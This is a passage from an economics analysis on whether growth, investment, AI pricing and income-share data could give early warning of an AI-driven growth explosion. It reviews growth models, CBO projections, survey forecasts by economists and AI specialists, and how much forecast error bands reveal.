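| 1.25 | 50% | 22 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 9 | 4.9 |

The slowest case starts with almost the same yearly rise in the capital share that Nordhaus measured and, counted from 2015, ends in 2094. His date is therefore a reasonable reading of the trend, but only if the elasticity and the growth of effective capital both stay roughly where they were. If both rose in 2026 to the values in the last row, the share would reach 80% around 2035.

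Growth of 50% a year is plausible for AI equipment alone, but the formula requires that rate for all capital, including buildings, vehicles and ordinary machines. If AI made up 1% of effective capital and grew by 50% a year while the rest grew by 3%, the total would at first grow by only 3.5%, and AI would take about twelve years to reach half. In the faster cases, most of the waiting time would therefore come after a long period in which AI was growing rapidly but was still too small to move the national capital share.

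The elasticity would have to change even more. Nordhaus's estimates for capital and labor run from 0.66 to 1.08. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, estimates it at 0.54, using data on nine industries in twelve rich countries between 1998 and 2019. When the elasticity is below one, the formula gives a negative result, and faster growth of capital lowers the capital share. For the later rows of the table to apply, businesses would have to replace workers with AI across most jobs, far more readily than they replaced them with earlier equipment. Some people expect AI to make this possible, but data from before 2020 cannot show whether it will.

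### What growth models imply about warning time

In many recent models, output requires a set of tasks, all of them necessary, some done by machines and some by people. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used such a model to explain how a few tasks that are hard to automate can hold back growth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these tasks "weak links".

This calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, which makes them hard to replace with one another. If tasks that account for 5% of all costs became free, output would rise by about 11%. At 50% of costs, output would quadruple, and at 90% it would rise a hundredfold. Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, so growth would speed up even if automation advanced evenly. But growth would already be high at the start. If another 5% of the original costs disappeared every year,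 output would grow by 11% in the first year, 21% in the tenth and 125% in the eighteenth. For growth to rise by only 0.1 percentage points, as on the late path in 2026, the tasks that became free that year could account for only 0.05% of costs.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate several speeds of automation with the same elasticity of 0.5. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task a person can. In their business-as-usual case, which resembles the model of Aghion and his coauthors, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and output grows by about 2% a year indefinitely. Steady growth therefore does not show that automation has stopped.

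If machines take over all tasks within twenty years instead, growth eventually settles at 18% a year. That figure follows from a short formula:

growth = (output per unit of capital − wear − impatience) ÷ 2 = (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.18.

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future, and the 2 measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 a year instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%. The growth rate thus depends heavily on how productive fully automated capital would be, which nobody has observed.

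Korinek and Suh's equations also show how soon faster automation would be detectable in the data. At the start, people perform about 39% of tasks. In the twenty-year case, machines take over one twentieth of those tasks in the first year, and people move to the remaining tasks. Even without new investment, output grows by 4.3% that year, compared with 0.9% in the business-as-usual case. With yearly noise of 1.5 percentage points, an economist would have an 80% chance of noticing this difference within about fifteen months, according to the detection formula. That is more than eighteen years before full automation. If automation took five years, output would grow by 17% in the first year.

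In this model, growth gives early warning of full automation only after the faster automation has begun, so it can't be used to predict when that will start. Korinek and Suh set the starting date and the speed themselves. They also assume that businesses automate a task as soon as machines can do it, so the warning comes sooner than it would in a real economy.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models the speed of automation as the result of a feedback loop in which production generates data, the data make AI better at more tasks, and the AI raises production. If people also reinvest part of their income, growth in the model becomes infinite at a finite date, even when tasks are hard to substitute for one another and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns.

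Farboodi and colleagues point out that, unlike in Nordhaus's model, growth can explode without the economy-wide elasticity of substitution between capital and labor ever exceeding one. The explosion depends instead on AI being able to fully replace people within each task it learns, and on its continuing to learn more tasks. A low economy-wide elasticity is therefore weak evidence against an explosion of this kind. But the feedback works through production across the economy, so output growth would probably speed up for some time before the explosion. The test of productivity growth would therefore still be useful, as it would on the gradual path.

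A late acceleration is easier to explain if the feedback happens mainly inside research. Korinek and Suh add a sector that produces new technology and show that growth can take off once machines do enough of that sector's work. Tom Davidson, whom they cite, also modeled in 2023 how growth could take off as AI approaches human ability. Few people work in AI research, so even a large rise in their productivity would hardly change national output at first. The effect would come later, when other businesses started using the better technology.

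Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has argued that economic output is a poor guide to how close AI is to transforming the world, because AI could gain decisive influence before it spreads through the economy. If he is right, growth figures are nearly useless for judging how capable AI is. They can still test claims about growth itself, although they would give little warning.

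### Reasons to expect a gradual rise

Some historical evidence supports the gradual path. In Britain, growth in total output rose about forty years before growth in output per person did. American factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors. If AI spreads in the same way, growth of 20% in 2034 would require widespread adoption by the mid-2020s, and the growth figures for 2026 would probably show it. On the late path, AI's contribution to growth would have to increase 256-fold in eight years, while companies are still building data centers and power stations and learning how to use the technology.

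However, slow adoption makes a growth explosion by 2034 unlikely regardless of the test results. Someone who is sure that new technologies take decades to spread should give both paths a low probability before seeing any test results. The tests are informative only for people who think a fast rise is possible but are unsure what shape it would take.

Nordhaus considers the objection that businesses take years or decades to learn to use technologies like steam or electricity. He broadly accepts it for past technologies, but argues that a singularity would be different because machines would replace human intelligence instead of multiplying it. In his example, cutting an airplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none raises output per pilot without limit. If machines also took over the work of automating other tasks, they might automate tasks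 faster than people could create new ones. He calls this highly speculative. Adoption could speed up in this way, but someone would still have to build the machines.

How much a negative test should lower the probability of an explosion by 2034 depends on how someone divides that probability between the gradual and late paths. Someone who gives each path 5% should lower the total from 10% to 7.4% after a negative test on the ten years to 2026, and should then consider the late path more than twice as likely as the gradual one. Someone who gives the gradual path 8% and the late path 2% should lower the total to 5.8%. A negative result therefore makes an explosion less likely, but makes it more likely that any explosion would come with little warning.

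### Investment as an earlier sign

Companies have to buy computers before they can use them, so investment should rise before productivity does. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) find that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. They cite forecasts, mostly from the companies themselves, of $755 billion in 2026, and estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. The 2026 figure equals 2.4% of US output, while telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s.

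Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to be for this spending to earn a normal return. They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so $155 billion in 2022 would have just maintained a stock of $620 billion. In their model, companies want capital in proportion to its productivity. If productivity rises by a factor *m*, they first expand the stock to 620 × *m* and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years. Total spending over 2024–27 comes to $2,452 billion, so

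2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + *m* − 1 + 0.75 × *m*),

which gives a value for *m* of about 2.7.

Because the AI sector is small, raising its productivity by that factor adds only about 5% to US output by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year over seven years. Wachter and Wachter then allow for another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, each with a 50% probability. One further jump brings the total gain in output to about 20%, and two bring it to 58%. They chose 50% to express maximum uncertainty, so the odds of zero, one or two further jumps (25%, 50% and 25%) are not estimates from investment data.

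The smallest of these gains, 0.8 points a year, might not show up in the growth figures even if it is real. With yearly noise of 1.5 points, it would have only a 41% chance of passing the usual test after all seven years. The largest gain averages 8.3 points a year and would be obvious by 2030, but would still fall well short of sustained growth of 20%.

About three quarters of the spending in the calculation had not yet happened in 2025. If spending had stayed at its 2025 level for two more years, the same equation would give a factor of 1.7. The method also measures what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be caught up in a bubble, as companies were when they laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Several companies may also be building for the same customers, each hoping to win the market. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the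 calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The factor then ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This makes competition a less likely explanation for the whole boom but does not rule out optimism that all five companies share.

Investment is a sensitive indicator with an unknown rate of false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a boom of this size would occur 90% of the time before an AI-driven acceleration and 20% of the time without one. Seeing the boom would then raise the probability of an acceleration from 10% to 33%. If booms occurred 60% of the time without an acceleration, the probability would rise only to 14%. Railroads and telecommunications are too few cases to show which false-alarm rate is more accurate, and neither led to growth close to 20%. Wachter and Wachter write that the boom is in the investment data "but not yet in productivity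 data". They also warn that people who are certain the boom will fail may be repeating the mistake of 2007 in reverse.

Wachter and Wachter's calculations also weaken Ramani and Wang's argument from low interest rates. People save less when they expect to be richer, which pushes rates up, but save more when they face more uncertainty, which holds rates down. At a moderate level of risk aversion, Wachter and Wachter calculate a rate on safe assets of 3.6% without AI, 3.8% after the smallest gain and 4.2% after the largest. They think these figures understate the increase, because the calculation leaves out part of the later growth in consumption. Still, rates move by several tenths of a point for many other reasons, so low rates would be only weak evidence against gains of this size.

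### The price and income share of AI capital

Bontadini and colleagues propose two other indicators: the cost of using AI capital for a year, and the share of income that goes to its owners. Both could change before total output does, but they are hard to interpret.

Bontadini and colleagues collected the prices of 21 AI models released between March 2023 and March 2026 and left two unusual ones out of the trend. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. The price per token fell by an estimated 24.5% a year, but the estimate is so uncertain that the price may have risen slightly. When they divided each price by the model's score on an index of AI capability, the decline was 38.5% a year, with a 95% interval of 14 to 56%.

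That adjustment is rough because the index has no natural zero. A model that scores 150 is not necessarily 15% more capable than one that scores 130, and a different scale would give a different rate of decline. More importantly, ordinary progress in computing can also make prices fall this fast. Computing costs fell even faster between 1940 and 2014 without an explosion in growth. A rapid decline in the price of AI is therefore likely whether or not an acceleration is coming, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. If the price had stopped falling, that would be better evidence against an acceleration.

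The income share should show whether AI is spreading beyond the companies that make it. According to Bontadini and colleagues, the share of US business income going to software has risen sharply since 2017, but mostly inside the industries that produce software, while the share of digital capital in other industries has risen only modestly. Part of the difference comes from accounting. When a bank rents AI over the internet, the national accounts usually record the payment as a current expense, like electricity, and the income as the AI company's profit. Counting such payments as capital income in the industries that pay them noticeably raises the share outside the software industry. However, the available figures do not separate AI from other cloud computing, so this correction overstates AI's part.

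It is also uncertain which way the share should move. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that every kind of capital they studied has an elasticity of substitution below one with every other input. Using these estimates, they project that if the price of computers, software and communications equipment fell 10% a year, the share of income going to that capital would reach zero within 30 years and labor's share would rise. Agriculture's share of the economy likewise shrank as it became more productive. AI capital could therefore spread quickly while its income share stayed flat or fell, and a test that requires a rising share would miss it.

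Their data end in 2019, and they caution that AI might change how businesses combine tasks, which could push the elasticities above one. A rising share outside the software industry would therefore suggest that AI replaces workers more readily than earlier technology did, but a flat share would be much harder to interpret.

Figures for single industries may be more useful than national totals for detecting an acceleration. Bontadini and colleagues report that software-producing industries make up about 6% of the US economy outside farming but contributed more than 40% of the rise in TFP growth after 2017. If output in those industries grew 10 percentage points faster than before, national growth would rise by only 0.6 points, which would take nearly 40 years to detect with 80% power. An economist looking directly at those industries would need about one year if the noise in their growth were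 4 points a year. However, fast growth in one small sector often does not spread to other sectors, as was the case for decades with computer manufacturing.

The AI business itself was still small in 2025. Bontadini and colleagues estimate worldwide sales of AI software and services at $72 billion, about 0.2% of US output. If sales grew by half in 2026 and all the growth were in the United States, they would add about 0.1 points to US growth. The late path assumes the same amount for 2026, so a small contribution from AI that year would not distinguish the late path from a future without any acceleration.

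### Which accelerations the negative results exclude

The power calculation can be repeated for other growth paths. The table assumes that a test covering the period from when growth began to change through the end of 2026 finds no break.

| Acceleration | Chance that the test would have detected it | A 10% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth 5 points faster since the start of 2026 | 95% | 0.5% |
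| Gradual path since 2016 | 58% | 4.7% |
| Growth 1 point faster since the start of 2023 | 38% | 6.8% |
| Late path since 2026 | 6% | 9.9% |
| Any acceleration that starts after 2026 | 5% | 10% |

A negative result nearly rules out a large jump that has already happened. It makes a long, gradual rise about half as likely, but is almost no evidence against an acceleration that has only just begun or has not yet started.

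The capital share adds a separate restriction, but only on the kind of singularity that Nordhaus modeled. To rise from about 40% in 2026 to 80% in 2034, the share would have to increase by an average of 5 percentage points a year, more than ten times as fast as it has since 2000.

The growth tests will become more informative if the late path does not appear. On that path, a test on a single year's growth has a 13% chance of detecting the acceleration in 2029, 28% in 2030, 69% in 2031 and more than 99% in 2032. Detection therefore first becomes more likely than not in 2031, and the full figures for that year would come out in early 2032. Anyone who relied on this test would have about two years' notice before growth passed 20%.

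## Surveys and official projections of growth with AI

CBO's projections already include a small boost to growth from AI. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average US growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. Bove (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* that CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would have been without AI.

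### How CBO adjusts for AI

The adjustment works through TFP. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, report that CBO adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in nonfarm business over the coming decade. It has published no figure for later years. Nonfarm businesses produce about 75% of US output, so the direct effect on total growth is

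0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 points a year,

or about 0.8% of output after ten years. Faster TFP growth also encourages investment, which raises output further. Using CBO's own analysis of alternative scenarios, Dynan and colleagues estimate that an increase in TFP growth five times as large would raise output by about 5% after a decade. One fifth of that is the 1% in CBO's forecast.

The effect of AI is hard to see in CBO's headline figures because other changes offset it. CBO (2026) forecasts about the same growth for the years after 2026 as it did in January 2025. It expects the spread of generative AI to raise growth and the slow growth of the labor supply to hold it back. Bove reports that CBO now expects the population to grow by only 0.3% a year, half the rate it projected a year earlier.

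Forecasters have a reasonable case for adding so little. Past productivity growth already includes the gains from earlier inventions, so extending that trend and then adding the full effect of AI may count some progress twice. Dynan and colleagues cite work by Charles Jones showing that US output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even though major technologies arrived only now and then. AI might likewise replace older sources of growth as they fade. But the same reasoning would have led a forecaster in 1995 to expect no acceleration from computers.

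CBO's figure is too small to check against national growth data. Detecting a rise of 0.1 points with 80% probability would take about 1,400 years of data, by the detection formula given earlier and assuming yearly noise of 1.5 points.

### Other projections

CBO's adjustment is close to the low end of published estimates, several of which Karger and colleagues collect. Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 points a year to TFP growth. In the Wharton Budget Model, a research group's model of the US economy, AI raises output by 1.5% by 2035. Researchers at the OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. Aghion and Bunel estimate that it will add 0.5 to 1.3 points a year to TFP growth, which implies a larger effect on output. Their highest figure is about as large as the American productivity breaks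 of the 1970s and 1990s.

The baseline forecasts differ less. Karger and colleagues compared nine forecasts of average US growth for 2025–29, including those of the IMF, the OECD and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Eight were between 1.9 and 2.1% a year, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%. In spring 2026, the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* raised the official outlook to 3.0% a year over eleven years.

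The CBO and White House forecasts differ partly because they follow different rules. CBO has to assume that current laws stay in place, while the administration assumes that Congress will adopt the president's budget. White House forecasts have also been more optimistic in the past. According to CBO, administration forecasts made between 1979 and 2018 overestimated five-year growth by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for CBO's own. Subtracting that average error of 0.5 points would still leave the White House forecast well above the others.

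Dynan, former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf and their colleagues examine how faster growth would affect the federal budget. In their most extreme scenario, AI adds a further 1 percentage point a year to TFP growth, permanently displaces many workers and sends all the extra income to owners of capital. Total growth would then be about 2.8% a year over the coming decade, slightly below the White House forecast. They do not assign probabilities to their scenarios because they consider this "exceedingly difficult".

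### What economists and AI specialists expect

Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, mainly on geopolitical questions. The survey took participants about eight hours on average.

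Participants considered three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. In each case, AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now, but businesses may not yet have adopted it.

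On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters put the probability of rapid progress at 12.6%, and the public put it at 18.1%.

The table shows each group's median forecast of average US growth, in percent a year. The "rapid" columns assume rapid AI progress by 2030.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid |
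|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI specialists | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The forecasts for 2025–29 are of little use for judging the full effect of rapid progress, because that period ends before AI would have to reach the abilities described for the end of 2030. The later forecasts are more useful. The median economist expected growth of 3.5% even fifteen years after AI surpasses people at most tasks, which is below the average of about 4.1% in 1951–73. AI specialists expected 5.3%. Both figures are far below the 18% that Korinek and Suh calculated for an economy in which machines do every task.

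In written explanations, economists most often said that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They gave electricity, cars and personal computers as examples of inventions that took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centers, as well as an aging population, lower immigration and trade conflicts.

Experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they expected different economic effects from highly capable AI, and less because they had different views of AI progress. Further technical progress would therefore have a limited effect on their forecasts. Judging by the medians, an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise the growth forecast for 2045–49 by only 1 percentage point. To expect explosive growth, that economist would also have to believe that slow adoption and scarce inputs will not hold the economy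 back.

The people who answered may not represent their professions. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI specialists, but only 147 (about 3%) completed the survey, and some respondents were later excluded because they did not meet the criteria. The survey weighted economists' answers by experience and region, but this cannot correct for a greater interest in AI among those who chose to take part. About a third of the economists worked on AI.

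The economists' forecast of 2.5% may be higher than most official and private ones because US growth had averaged 2.4% over 2021–25. Participants received historical data with the questions, and people in all four groups may have extrapolated from the recent past, as productivity forecasters did before both US breaks. Selection is probably not the main reason for the higher forecast, because superforecasters gave the same figure and 38 of the 54 invited took part.

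### How likely they think very fast growth is

A central forecast shows very little about the probability of an extreme outcome. CBO tries to place its projections in the middle of the range of possible outcomes, so that the actual result is about equally likely to be higher or lower. Suppose its forecasters expect 1.9% growth, with a typical error of 1.2 points, and then decide there is also a 10% chance of explosive growth. The middle of the range would rise only to about 2.1%, but if explosive growth meant 20%, the probability-weighted average would rise to 3.7%. Recent Federal Reserve forecasts show the most likely outcome, which would not change.

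In the survey by Karger and colleagues, participants gave a growth rate that they thought had only a 10% chance of being exceeded. In the economists' pooled distribution for 2025–29, that rate was 4.6%. As a group, the economists therefore saw less than a 10% chance of even 5% growth, let alone 20%.

Under rapid progress, the median economist saw a 10% chance of growth above 5.5% in 2025–29 and above 7.0% in 2045–49. Since economists gave rapid progress by 2030 an average probability of 14%, the chance of both rapid progress by then and growth above 7% in the late 2040s is roughly

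14% × 10% = 1.4%.

This leaves out cases where progress is slower at first but catches up after 2030, so it is not the total probability of such growth. AI specialists considered such growth much more likely. Assuming rapid progress, they typically gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 9.3%.

These answers contradict a confident prediction of explosive growth more directly than CBO's forecast does. They also show that a minority of economists gave high growth considerably more weight than the median economist did. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' distributions under rapid progress, the growth rate with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 2045–49 rose from 7.0% to 8.4%.

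The survey by Karger and colleagues cannot show how much probability anyone gave to growth of 20%. They treated all growth above 10% as 10% in the pooled distributions, and participants did not state any percentile above the 90th. An economist who thought 20% growth had a 3% chance could have given the same answers as one who thought it impossible.

### What CBO's past errors measure

CBO bases its margins of error on its forecasting record. In its 2023 review, CBO found a typical error of 1.2 percentage points in its forecasts of average growth over five years, or 1.1 points for the shorter period that it uses to compare itself with other forecasters. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more.

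If forecast errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, about two thirds of outcomes will be within one typical error of the forecast. In February 2023, CBO's central forecast was growth of 1.9% a year, and CBO estimated about a two-thirds chance that growth would average between 0.6% and 3.1%.

Growth of 20% is about fifteen typical errors above the center of that range:

(20 − 1.9) ÷ 1.2 ≈ 15.

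On a bell curve, the probability of an outcome that far above the center is less than one in 10^50. No forecaster could know that anything about the economy is that unlikely. By the same reasoning, the New York Fed's error for 2008 should have occurred about once in a million forecasts, but it happened within a year.

The calculation also compares a single year's growth with a five-year average. On the late path described earlier, growth passes 20% in 2034 but averages about 12% over 2030–34. That average is still more than eight typical errors above CBO's forecast, and would have almost no chance of occurring if forecast errors followed a bell curve.

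A bell curve fitted to past errors gives a reasonable estimate of how often ordinary errors occur, but not of the probability of an event that comes from a different process and has never happened in the sample. CBO's record covers growth from 1976 to 2022, which contains only nine separate five-year periods. If explosive growth had a constant 28% chance of starting in each period, the chance of seeing none in nine periods would still be about 5%. The forecasting record alone therefore cannot rule out even a probability that high.

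A longer history, such as the one Ramani and Wang use, gives a tighter limit. By the same standard, two centuries without an explosion, or 40 five-year periods, would rule out a constant probability above about 7% per period. But people who expect AI to cause an explosion think the probability is close to zero until machines can do most human work. If they are right, the earlier periods are almost no evidence about the coming ones.

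CBO's ranges allow for ordinary breaks in trend. Its 2026 projections give ranges that have a two-thirds chance of containing average growth in nominal output, which includes inflation: 3.7 to 6.0% a year for the two years to the end of 2026, and 2.7 to 5.1% for the twelve years to the end of 2036. If errors were independent from year to year, the twelve-year range would be only about 0.9 points wide. It is 2.4 points wide, slightly wider than the two-year range, so CBO assumes that errors in forecasting growth or inflation can persist for a decade, as errors in productivity forecasts did in Britain after 2008.

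A two-thirds range is still a poor guide to the probability of explosive growth. If CBO's forecasters had added a 10% chance of explosive growth in 2023 and kept the same probability above the top of the range, the top would have risen only from 3.1% to about 3.7%. With a 2% chance, it would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### The forecasters' defense

CBO (2026) calls its projections "highly uncertain", and Bove reports that CBO lists growth from AI among the main uncertainties. Its forecast of 1.8% growth therefore does not rule out a structural break. Criticizing CBO for not forecasting an explosion makes sense only if the critic thinks an explosion is more likely than not. Otherwise, the middle outcome should stay close to ordinary growth.

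Forecasters can also argue that most supposed causes of a break do not produce one. Raising a growth forecast after each of the economic liberalizations that Hausmann and colleagues studied would usually have been wrong. There is no comparable count of predictions about new technologies, so the false-alarm rate for claims about AI is unknown.

A budget office has good reason to keep its central forecast cautious until the evidence for faster growth is stronger, because a false alarm could be expensive. Dynan and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.5 points a year of TFP growth would reduce federal debt after thirty years by 39% of GDP, about half of the increase that CBO projects. If Congress spent the expected savings in advance and the growth did not arrive, the debt from that spending would remain.

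CBO could keep its cautious central forecast of 1.8% and separately publish the probability that growth will average more than 5%. Its forecasters would have to use judgment to estimate that probability, because it cannot be calculated from past forecast errors, but readers could then tell whether CBO considered such growth unlikely or had never considered it.
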